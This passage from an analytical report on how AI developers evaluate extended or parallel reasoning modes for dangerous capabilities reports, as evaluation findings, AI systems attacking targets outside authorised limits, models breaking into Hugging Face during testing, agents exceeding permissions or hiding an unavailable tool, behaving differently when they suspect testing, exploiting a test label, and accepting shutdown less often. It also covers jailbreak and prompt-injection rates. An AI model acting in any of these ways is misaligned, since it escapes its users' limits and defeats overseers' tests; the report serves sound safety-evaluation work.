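Further training makes premise 1 false. A selector that the developer trained separately also undermines premise 2, because it gives the system a skill that the standard model may lack.

A developer can argue that it only needs to retest what the additional training could have changed. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model trained further from GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran new biology evaluations and left out results for abilities it considered comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints because it added no training aimed at cyber skills afterward. It skipped the self-improvement tests because the new version matched the old one on several general intelligence evaluations.

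Retesting only the skills that extra training targeted is reasonable when a developer can predict what the training will affect. However, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's extra training was in reasoning and mathematics, while its new safety alert concerned CBRN weapons. A developer that retested only reasoning and mathematics would have missed the alert, whether the training or parallel thinking caused it.

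### The margin test

Even if premise 4 is only partly true, a standard result can cover the extended mode when it leaves enough room below the threshold:

standard score + largest plausible gain < threshold

The gain here is the difference in score between the configuration the developer tested and the strongest one it sells. A developer that ran 16 attempts at maximum effort needs to allow for a smaller gain than one that ran a single attempt at medium effort. On tests where a lower score is better, the signs reverse.

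OpenAI used this logic informally in 2025, when it tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because the standard model was already near the High threshold. Applying it more strictly requires a number for the largest plausible gain, which is hard to find.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra and virus shells

As it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested Astra on predicting how well modified shells of adeno-associated virus (AAV) would assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The simple baseline was again 0.288 and the indicative threshold 0.600.

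Astra's correlation of 0.528 would have to rise by 0.072 to reach the threshold. That is 14% of its score, or 30% of its lead over the baseline. Sampling error could account for part of this gap, because with 1,100 variants to predict, the correlation has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.045.

OpenAI doesn't state the reasoning effort for this test. If it followed its August rule and used maximum effort, the remaining gain would come from parallel attempts and extra agents. If it used a lower effort, the allowance also has to include the effect of longer thinking.

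Gains vary too much between benchmarks to estimate one from another. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reported that going from one attempt to four raised Astra's score by 11.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 12.8, but the extra attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures and only 29% of Sol's. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra closed 11% of the gap to a perfect score on SEC-Bench Pro and 28% on Terminal-Bench. Applying those percentages to Astra's AAV result would raise it to about 0.58 or 0.66, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Neither estimate means much, because the AAV result is a correlation, not a share of tasks solved.

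A better estimate starts from what parallel attempts would do on this particular task. A system could average the predictions from several attempts, which cancels some of their separate errors. If each attempt has a correlation r with the true results, and any two attempts have a correlation ρ with each other, the average of k attempts has a correlation of:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations between predictions on the same scale, and should be close for rank correlations. With r = 0.528 and 16 attempts, it gives 0.555 when ρ is 0.9, which is below the 0.600 threshold, and 0.623 when ρ is 0.7, which is above it. Even with unlimited attempts, averaging can reach the threshold only if ρ is below about 0.77.

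OpenAI hasn't published ρ, but there is a hint that it might be high. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and GPT-6 Sol 0.534, almost the same as Astra, although Astra is much stronger on many other tests. One explanation is that all three models use similar methods and make similar mistakes, in which case averaging would help little. But a longer search might also find a better method, which the formula doesn't account for.

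Astra would probably stay below 0.600 in an extended mode, but passing the margin test requires a good reason to believe the largest plausible gain is below 0.072. A few repeated runs would be enough for a first estimate of ρ.

### One score and the overall rating

The table uses the Astra result closest to each threshold, including results from a version trained not to refuse. But a developer's rating seldom depends on a single score. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, and the other three results were much further from the threshold.

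| What the model predicts | Astra | Indicative threshold | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well AAV shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 | 14% higher |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% higher |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | 67% higher |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | 25% lower |

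The percentages come from different scales, so they can be compared only roughly. An extended mode that crossed only the AAV threshold might not have changed the rating. In August, OpenAI used a majority rule for its three Critical tests in biology. The updated Sol had already scored below the threshold on two of them, so OpenAI skipped the AAV test, which could no longer affect the outcome.

That saved effort, but it made the rating depend on the other two tests. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was retiring both, partly because of flaws it had found, and kept the AAV test. When the tests are weak, a majority result is a poor reason to leave a narrow margin unexamined.

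The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI calls 0.600 preliminary and bases it on expert guidance. For the three newer tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts, said that setting a threshold is difficult, and expects to make changes as it learns more. It has already changed earlier thresholds. Between the GPT-5.5 system card in April and the August update, it lowered the threshold for concern from 50% to 30% for picking a binding protein and raised it from 80% to 90% for designing DNA.

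If OpenAI lowered the AAV threshold by 12%, Astra's existing score would meet it without any extra computation. The protein threshold fell by 40%, so a cautious margin test would compare the extended mode's likely score with the lowest threshold that experts could reasonably defend, not just with the published one.

### When the difference between modes matters little

If a developer already treats a model as above a threshold, a higher score from the extended mode can't change that rating. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the hands-on laboratory test, just below the 80% threshold. An extended mode might reach 80%, but OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology and applies the matching safeguards.

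OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it reused Astra's capability findings for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and often delegate work to subagents. In cybersecurity, Astra is already at Critical, the top level, so even a large gain would not change the rating. In biology, Astra is only at High, so reusing the findings assumes that dots remain below Critical. The narrow AAV margin also applies to dots.

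A settled rating also doesn't determine how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI adapted GPT-5.6's safeguards to each model's capabilities, so a large gain within the High range could still require stronger safeguards.

The difference between modes also matters little when the standard score is far below the threshold. Astra's DNA designs beat those of a free design tool 11.27% of the time, and the threshold is 90%. On an earlier version of this test, Pro mode added 2.7 points to GPT-5.5's score. A gain ten times as large would still leave Astra at less than half the threshold.

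Scores at or near zero need more care, because a model with such a score can still be close to succeeding. Astra scored 0.0% on the protein test, where the threshold was 30%. A system that worked out that each task had only one right answer could score 20% by guessing at random, with no improvement in biology. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". An extended mode has more time to find such clues, so a score of zero on this test was weak evidence of a wide margin below the threshold.

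### Using a stronger model's results for a weaker one

Developers also reason in the opposite direction, from a more capable model to a less capable one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Pro. Pro hadn't reached any critical level, so Google concluded that Flash, which is less capable, was unlikely to reach one either.

This inference is safer than the proxy argument because it requires only that the tested system be at least as capable as the untested one, with no estimate of the largest plausible gain. By the same reasoning, a developer can test the extended mode and apply a reassuring result to the standard mode, as Google did in most areas for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the stronger system crosses a threshold, the developer can test the weaker one separately or give it the same safeguards, which may be more than it needs.

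The ranking can still be wrong for a particular skill. In 2025, OpenAI found that the smaller GPT-5 Thinking Mini did better than GPT-5 Thinking at attacking simulated networks. Without hints, Mini completed one scenario in 2 of 30 trials, while the larger model completed none. OpenAI said the likely reason was that the larger model usually worked for a shorter time. More recently, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting how the bacterial virus and its host's DNA would evolve.

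Developers can reduce this risk by first comparing the models in the same area. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, after checking that Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level biology tests. Sol had stayed below the Critical thresholds, so the comparison gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for skipping the Critical tests on Luna.

Behaviour doesn't consistently change in one direction as capability increases. A more capable model isn't necessarily more or less likely to refuse a harmful request, as the GPT-6 family shows.

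| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk biology requests despite a jailbreak | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Refusing cyber requests despite a jailbreak | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Taking an unauthorised action suggested on a message board (lower is better) | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Applying Astra's biology result to Luna would have made Luna look much safer than it is. On the other two tests, Sol did worse than both the stronger and the weaker model, so testing only those two would have missed its problem. The last row counts only runs in which the model found the message board, which Luna did less often than the others.

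For Gemini 3 Flash, Google reused only the dangerous-capability results. It tested Flash itself for content safety, tone and unjustified refusals, and had specialist teams probe it for harmful behaviour. OpenAI similarly reused Astra's capability findings for dots but ran new alignment tests, even though the two had the same weights.

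## Does longer or parallel thinking change behaviour and safeguards?

Extra thinking can make a model's behaviour safer or less safe. It gives the model more time to apply its safety rules, but on a long task it also leads the model to meet more obstacles and take more actions, each of which is another chance to go beyond what the user authorised.

A model can consider a rule in its reasoning and still break it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes AISI's tests on simulated hacking exercises. In a subset of runs likely to cause trouble, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning, yet often attacked targets outside them. Clearer instructions made a large difference. Astra broke the limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often suspected that the exercise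 was a simulation, so it might act differently outside a simulation.

### Deep Think's content-safety scores

Google DeepMind ran five automated comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the standard 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Change from 2.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −16.3% | Fewer violations |
| Safety in several languages | −1.0% | Slightly fewer violations |
| Safety of text about images | +2.1% | Slightly more violations, none of them egregious |
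| Tone of refusals | +16.3% | Better tone |
| Following instructions while staying safe | −9.9% | Worse |

A negative number is an improvement in the first three rows, which count policy violations, but a worsening in the last two, which score desirable behaviour. Google calls the figures absolute changes, so they are probably percentage points, but it doesn't give the underlying rates for either model.

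The improvement in text safety and the loss in instruction following are probably connected. Google counts unnecessary refusals as failures to follow instructions, and found that Deep Think sometimes refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses more of everything will break fewer content rules, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The scores don't show how much of the 16.3-point drop came from added refusals.

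These scores come from software-graded tests during development, not from human review or attempts by specialists to break the model. Google also had evaluators outside the development team test the model with prompts that the developers hadn't seen. They reached the more modest conclusion that content safety was similar to 2.5 Pro's or better. Deep Think's extra training may also have caused some of the differences.

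### Refusals with thinking switched on and off

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can switch thinking on and off without changing the weights. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The researchers generated 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and used four classifiers to identify refusals.

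For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority response (comply or refuse) was the same with thinking on or off. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, three of the models tended to comply more often with both kinds, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Deep Think's fewer violations and more frequent refusals resemble the GPT-OSS result.

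Reasoning beyond the first fifth rarely changed the outcome, even when the researchers forced a model to continue past its normal stopping point. They could also predict refusals from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. For most prompts, the outcome seems to be largely determined before the model starts to reason.

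*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that longer reasoning made little difference to refusals. The researchers tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget.

*SafeRBench* (2025) reports that, within the Qwen3 family, thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but mid-sized models safer. If an 8-billion-parameter model counts as mid-sized, this conflicts with both of the other studies. Qwen3-8B complied more often with thinking on in one study and barely changed with longer thinking in the other.

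The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. *SafeRBench* measures both whether the model refuses and how usable its harmful answers are. The largest model's unsafe answers became more actionable with thinking on, which could happen even if it refused just as often. A study that counts only refusals would miss this change, which is to be expected from a mode designed to give better answers.

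### Explicit rules and outside pressure

Extra thinking helped more in Wu and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, in which the text a model reads contains instructions it shouldn't follow. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with a thinking budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. It also became better at protecting a secret in its own prompt, with its success rate rising from about 60% to 80%. The researchers credit their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions and so gave them a rule to check the text against when they had more time. Requests for harmful help are often more ambiguous, and models have no such simple rule for judging them.

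Thinking also seems to make models harder to persuade. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off and found that they resisted persuasion much better with it on. This is useful against a manipulative user, but less so when the user is correcting the model's mistake.

Results from *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, are less consistent. Switching on low-effort thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on the test's main measure when the pressure came from a company policy memo. With another kind of memo, the average fell from 51.1% to 35.5%, but the median difference between paired trials was zero, and a statistical test found no consistent effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching on thinking also changed the setting that controls how random the answers are, so the results can't isolate the effect of thinking.

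### Stated preferences and confidence

The best-known sign that longer reasoning can worsen behaviour is a change in what models say about being shut down. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, such as how they felt about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek's R1.

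The researchers focused on these questions because the trends were clear. Most of the 15 safety-related tasks they ran showed flat or noisy results, so the Sonnet finding is weak evidence of a general tendency. It also concerns stated preferences rather than actions, and Sonnet's responses often included doubts about whether those preferences were real.

A model's confidence could also change with effort. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 was somewhat less well calibrated in multi-agent mode than as a single agent. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can also make a model overconfident. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions under four reasoning budgets.

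The paper's numbers don't support the argument. It reports that calibration error fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with a heavy one, but also that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because calibration error, as the paper defines it, can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether a larger budget improves or worsens calibration.

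### Long runs and chains of tasks

None of these studies tests an agent over a long working session, though OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, come closer. The company gave Astra simulated deadlines of up to a year, with tools to check the time and wait, and compared the results with those at the maximum reasoning budget. The table shows how often Astra failed.

| Failure | Maximum reasoning | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
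|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a warning | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Not admitting that its search tool was unavailable | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Neither failure became clearly more common as the deadline lengthened. The choice of model mattered far more. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test 77.8% of the time. A longer deadline doesn't necessarily mean more work, though. OpenAI notes that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so its lower failure rate there may reflect less engagement.

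Giving the agent more tasks did lead to more violations. In another test, dots handled a series of related tasks in one environment. Their permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and they had to work out the new limits from business records and context. OpenAI's graders flagged 8.6% of runs for going beyond the intended task when there were seven tasks in total, and 19.7% when there were twelve. None of the violations was severe. A typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

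If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate to only about 14%. The reported rate is higher, so later tasks may be riskier than earlier ones, perhaps because the agent has more old permissions and information to confuse with the current ones. Explicit reasoning budgets gave similar results with seven tasks and better results with twelve. An extended mode may therefore be riskier because it takes on longer jobs, even if thinking harder about each step helps.

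### The case for testing behaviour only at the lowest effort

OpenAI's August rule is reasonable because a small rise in bad answers at the most-used setting would affect the most people. The studies of refusals also suggest that longer thinking changes few outcomes. But the lowest setting isn't reliably the worst, since three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often with thinking enabled.

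A rarely used setting can also cause most of the harm. Suppose 95% of an agent's runs use the lowest effort and overstep once in 10,000 runs, while 5% use the highest effort and overstep once in 100. The high-effort runs would cause about 84% of the incidents. These rates are invented, but a developer that tests only the lowest effort can't rule them out.

Rare failures are hard to find even when a test uses the right setting. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and found 34 cases of seriously misaligned behaviour, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test of 500 tasks would have a 73% chance of finding none. The replay regenerated only the last turn of each conversation, so it is poorly suited to finding problems that build up over a series of tasks.

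OpenAI reported results for Astra's main alignment tests at maximum effort, the opposite end of the scale from the August rule. But a model that thinks for longer may be more likely to notice that it is being tested, which is a weakness of high-effort tests. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A good result at the highest effort therefore can't replace tests at lower settings, and Gema and colleagues recommend testing the full range of reasoning lengths.

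### One merged answer from many attempts

Parallel modes add a selector, which can change behaviour even if every attempt behaves exactly as the standard mode does. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, and a parallel mode makes 16 independent attempts. Choosing an attempt at random would leave the rate at 2%, and a majority vote would reduce it almost to zero. A selector that always preferred a full answer to a refusal would raise it to about 28%, the chance that at least one attempt complies. The standard mode's refusal rate is therefore not enough to predict the parallel mode's.

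In practice, attempts at the same request aren't independent. Ri and colleagues found that refusals are largely predictable before the reasoning starts, which suggests that, for most requests, nearly all attempts will have the same outcome. A selector would then matter mainly for borderline requests, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. If a test contained only obvious cases, the two modes could score the same even if they differed greatly on borderline requests. Grok 4.20's nearly equal refusal scores in its two modes are reassuring only to the extent that xAI's test included borderline requests.

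The selector offers less protection when the attempts are agents that can act, because discarding an agent's output doesn't recall an email it has already sent. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt-injection attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a team of agents reading the same untrusted material, this kind of figure is more relevant than the success rate of a single attempt, because one hijacked agent may be enough to cause harm.

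Merging parallel attempts into one answer also limits what people and classifiers can check. A user who receives one confident answer can't see that five of the 16 attempts produced different answers, or that the model misreported its work in one of them. A classifier that reads only the final answer misses the same things. Checking only the final answer may be enough for plain text, since discarded text never reaches the user, but it isn't enough for agents, whose discarded attempts may have changed files or contacted other people.

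The final answer can also look safe when the reasoning behind it doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that as reasoning budgets grew, safety scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% for the reasoning, while the final answers stayed about as safe. A mode that runs 16 lines of reasoning in parallel produces far more of this text, and merging them could carry some of it into the answer. OpenAI found with GPT-5.5 that monitors were more informative when they could read a model's reasoning than when they could see only its actions, though the readability of that reasoning can vary with effort.

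## How can a slow and costly mode be tested before release?

An extended mode costs more per answer and takes longer to respond than the standard mode. Developers also tend to finish it last, when little time remains for testing. Google, for example, ran most of its dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a preliminary implementation. Outside testers are short of time even for standard modes. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some get days with a new model instead of weeks, and they often share one connection that limits how many requests they can send.

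### A worked budget

The cost of a test is the number of tasks times the number of repeats times the cost of each run. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TrustList, storing input for reuse costs $10 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.40. OpenRouter sells the Pro variant at the same list price per token, so Pro costs more because it uses more tokens.

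Suppose a test has 100 tasks and five repeats, and the extended mode makes 16 full attempts per answer, though OpenAI doesn't publish the real number. On expert questions, each attempt reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50,000. On agent tasks, each attempt uses 10 million tokens: 9.5 million of reread input, 300,000 of new input and 200,000 of output.

| Test | One standard run | 500 standard runs | 500 extended runs |
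|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | $2.04 | $1,020 | $16,320 |
| Agent tasks | $14.80 | $7,400 | $118,400 |

Running both tests in three risk areas would cost about $25,000 in the standard mode and $404,000 in the extended one. A nonprofit might struggle to pay the second amount, but large developers already spend on this scale. One measured part of OpenAI's automated attempts to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost $200,000.

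OpenAI halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. This helps with the expert questions but not much with the agent tasks, because an agent needs each reply before it can take its next step.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. If an agent task takes six hours in the extended mode and testers can run ten at once, 500 runs take 12.5 days. With 50 at once, they take 2.5 days. Testers can also save time by running fewer tasks. Running each of the 30 most informative tasks three times, ten at once, would take 54 hours and cost about $21,000.

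### Comparing both modes on the same hard tasks

The simplest direct test is to run both modes on a small set of hard tasks, with the same tools, prompts and grading, and count the tasks on which the results differ. Testers take the tasks from an evaluation where the standard mode is near a threshold. They favour tasks that the standard mode solves only some of the time, since a task it always solves can't show a gain.

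Testers should run the standard mode again even if they already have results for it. If they chose tasks because the standard mode failed them once, some of those failures were bad luck. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task would solve about 30% of them on a second try. Without the rerun, testers would credit the extended mode with an improvement that the standard mode would also have shown.

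Suppose the standard mode solves 50 of 100 tasks and the extended mode solves 60. If each mode had attempted a different set of 100, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±14 points, and the lead could easily be chance, partly because one set might have been easier. Using the same tasks for both modes removes that source of error, so only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If the extended mode alone solves b of n tasks and the standard mode alone solves c, the margin is approximately:

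±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 15 and c = 5, this is ±8.5 points, so the 10-point lead is probably real.

Evaluators planning a test also have to allow for a real gain looking smaller by luck. If the modes disagree on about 20 of the 100 tasks, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. If each mode ran on a separate set of tasks, the difference would have to be about 20 points. Many gains are smaller. Pro mode added 7 points to GPT-5.5's biochemistry score, and detecting a gain of that size would take about 320 shared tasks. Detecting the 3 points that ultra added to GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding software flaws would take about 1,700.

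Running each task several times also helps. With five runs per task in each mode, the test could detect a difference of five to six points if all the disagreements came from chance. Repeats would help less if the extended mode were really better at some tasks and worse at others.

A test that finds no clear difference between the modes doesn't show that they are equal. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the extended mode solves 12 that the standard mode fails, and fails 8 that the standard mode solves. Its lead is 4 points with a margin of ±9, so the true gain could be as high as 13. A developer that ran only the standard mode on the full evaluation should add 13 points to that score, not 4, before comparing it with the threshold.

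Because a comparison uses the real product, it includes the effects of the selector and any extra training. But the result applies only to the skill tested, as Deep Think's uneven results showed. Testers can compare behaviour the same way, using borderline requests instead of hard tasks, but 100 requests will probably miss rare failures.

### Projecting from a curve

Testers can also run the standard mode at several budgets, plot the score against computation and extend the curve to the extended mode's budget. If the score rises by g points with each doubling, the projection is:

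projected score = score at largest tested budget + g × log₂(released budget / largest tested budget)

Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 million tokens, 45% with 2 million and 50% with 4 million, a gain of 5 points per doubling. An extended mode that uses 64 million tokens is four doublings beyond the last measurement, so its projected score is 70%. Any error in the gain per doubling is multiplied by four, so if the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points, the projection ranges from 62% to 78%. Testers can check the method by predicting the 4-million-token score from the other two, and by running a few tasks at the full 64 million.

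McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations that would improve such projections:

- Evaluators should report capability over a range of budgets. Where possible, they should show whether a gain comes from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, or solving them with less computation.
- They should document and justify the test protocol, including whether a model can resubmit answers and whether the software reveals which ones are right.
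- When they track progress between models, they should compare them at matched budgets within a large shared range. AISI likewise found that raising the caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

How far to extend the curve depends partly on what an attacker would pay. In a May 2026 article, *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Tommaso Cerruti proposed that safety tests account for attackers who spend heavily and adapt. They might try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve their attacks, or put more computation into promising attempts. An attacker who expects $1 million from a successful attack would, on average, gain by paying less than $10,000 to raise the chance of success by one percentage point.

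Cerruti recommends stating the conditions under which each safety claim holds. A claim such as "below the threshold at up to $1,000 per task" would let readers see whether an extended mode costs more than the tested limit. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also called for curves of performance against computation. A spending limit alone isn't enough, though, because the same money can buy one long attempt or many short ones, with different results.

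### Why a curve may flatten

The test protocol may produce a flat performance curve even when more computation would help. Time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long working text can end a run that might have succeeded.

When models got no feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, the rule against repeated answers ended more than nine in ten runs on four of the five main benchmarks. Most runs never reached the token cap, so raising it would have made little difference, though a fresh attempt or a different search method might still have improved the score. The software also allowed only 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, so even at the largest total budgets, the curves can't show how a mode that reasons for 100,000 tokens before acting would perform.

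An easy test also produces a flat curve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities during training inflated the score.

Before relying on a flat curve, testers should find out why the runs stopped and remove the obstacle if they can. For example, when OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitGym, it capped only the tokens, not the time. If fresh attempts and different software don't raise the score either, the model is more likely to be the limit.

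### Imitating the mode with standard runs

If the extended mode isn't ready, testers can approximate it with the standard mode. They run the standard model several times on each task, have it add a summary of its reasoning to each answer, and ask a model to choose the best answer. They can start on an early checkpoint, before the developer has finished the selector that the extended mode will use.

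Attackers can do much the same at little cost. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), estimates that about $36 of computing could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by over 40% with fairly simple methods. A test without repeated attempts therefore underestimates what even a poorly funded attacker could do.

The score with the homemade selector is probably a low estimate for a mode that makes the same number of attempts, because the developer's selector is likely to be better. Pass@k is a high estimate because it assumes a perfect selector. Suppose eight attempts per task score 48% with the homemade selector and 66% with a perfect one. A better selector wouldn't be enough to reach a threshold of 70%. If the threshold is 60%, the real mode could score above or below it, so the developer needs to test that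 mode directly.

Testers don't need new runs for every value of k. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if two of 20 runs succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 65%.

Neither estimate covers a mode that has had further training or one whose attempts share partial results. Outsiders often don't know whether a mode has either feature, so the developer can better judge what an imitation can show.

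### Rerunning the full evaluation near a threshold

If the standard score is close to a threshold, or a small comparison shows a large gain, the developer can repeat the whole evaluation in the extended mode, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 Pro in biology. In the worked budget, this would cost about $135,000 for one risk area.

This approach can miss a large gain in an area where the standard mode seemed safe. A developer can reduce that risk by running a small comparison in every area before choosing which evaluations to repeat.

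Some evidence, such as studies of how much AI helps people with laboratory work, takes too long to collect again in the last few days before a launch. For Astra's biology assessment, OpenAI ran new question-based tests but relied on earlier studies of this kind.

A rerun can also focus on the risks that a new configuration adds. OpenAI's dots agents read incoming email as they work, so OpenAI tested whether malicious messages could manipulate them. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. With only 100 runs, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in as many as about 3% of runs.

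Testing a powerful configuration can itself be dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026, without a person directing them. OpenAI later tightened its controls and paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards for Astra. Tests of an extended mode with its protections turned down need to be isolated, so developers should prepare an isolated environment before the mode is ready.

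### Checking the released configuration

Before launch, the developer should confirm that customers will get the system that testers measured. It should record every part of the tested configuration, from the checkpoint to the safeguards, and compare that record with the release settings. It should then rerun a fixed set of tasks through the product.

Checking the number of tokens used is also useful, because it would expose a service that silently ran the standard mode instead. OpenRouter warned that Amazon's Bedrock does this.

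A short check will usually find common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects 5% of requests, a check of 50 requests has a 92% chance of including at least one that is affected. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 40%. The check also can't detect changes the developer makes later.

Configuration errors reach published results. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original tests.

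A configuration problem also kept AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. Letting AISI repeat its test on the launch version would have answered the objection.

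### What outside testers receive

An outside tester can use these methods only with the access and time the developer provides. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about four organisations' access to GPT-6 Astra.

| Tester | Version tested | Settings and limits |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoints, including one trained not to refuse, and two configurations with safeguards | Safeguard classifiers off for capability tests |
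| Apollo Research | A near-final version | Three days, including two with high-volume access and visible reasoning; results at extra-high and maximum effort |
| AISI | Not stated | Limited time; no completed agent tests of how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour |
| Irregular | Not stated | Isolated environments without public internet access |

OpenAI doesn't describe any of these as a test of Astra Pro, and its own staff ran the hacking tests with 64 subagents. By contrast, Google had independent testers assess Gemini 2.5 Deep Think itself in 2025.

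In three days, Apollo was able to run one simulated research task 10,000 times with Astra. If each run were a six-hour agent task in an extended mode, and ten ran at once, three days would allow only 120 runs. A developer that adds a slower mode therefore needs to give testers more time or capacity to get comparable evidence.

AISI also had access to two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and used the older one for its initial evaluation. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. The initial evaluation therefore probably understated what the later version could do. AISI gave the newer checkpoint a large token budget, but ran it in AISI's own software rather than in a commercial extended mode.

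Testers have little power to demand better access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily and testers must "stay on their good side". He blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Some evaluators want to start testing during training instead of just before release. That would give them more time with the underlying model, but they would still need to check the extended mode once it was complete.

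### Testing immediately after release

Independent researchers can avoid asking for early access by testing a mode as soon as customers can buy it. The researchers whose accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro cost $6,000 proposed a team of one to three people within an existing organisation. They saw cost as the main obstacle but thought funders would be willing to pay.

Such a team would test the configuration that customers use. The 500 extended question runs in the worked budget would cost about $8,000 if OpenAI's batch discount applied to Pro. But the team would usually have to leave refusals and classifiers on, which would make low scores hard to interpret. Running hundreds of tasks could also be impractical if the mode were available only in a consumer app.

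By then the mode would already be public. A worrying result could lead the developer to strengthen the mode's safeguards or withdraw it, but if the tests took two weeks, attackers would have had two weeks to use it.

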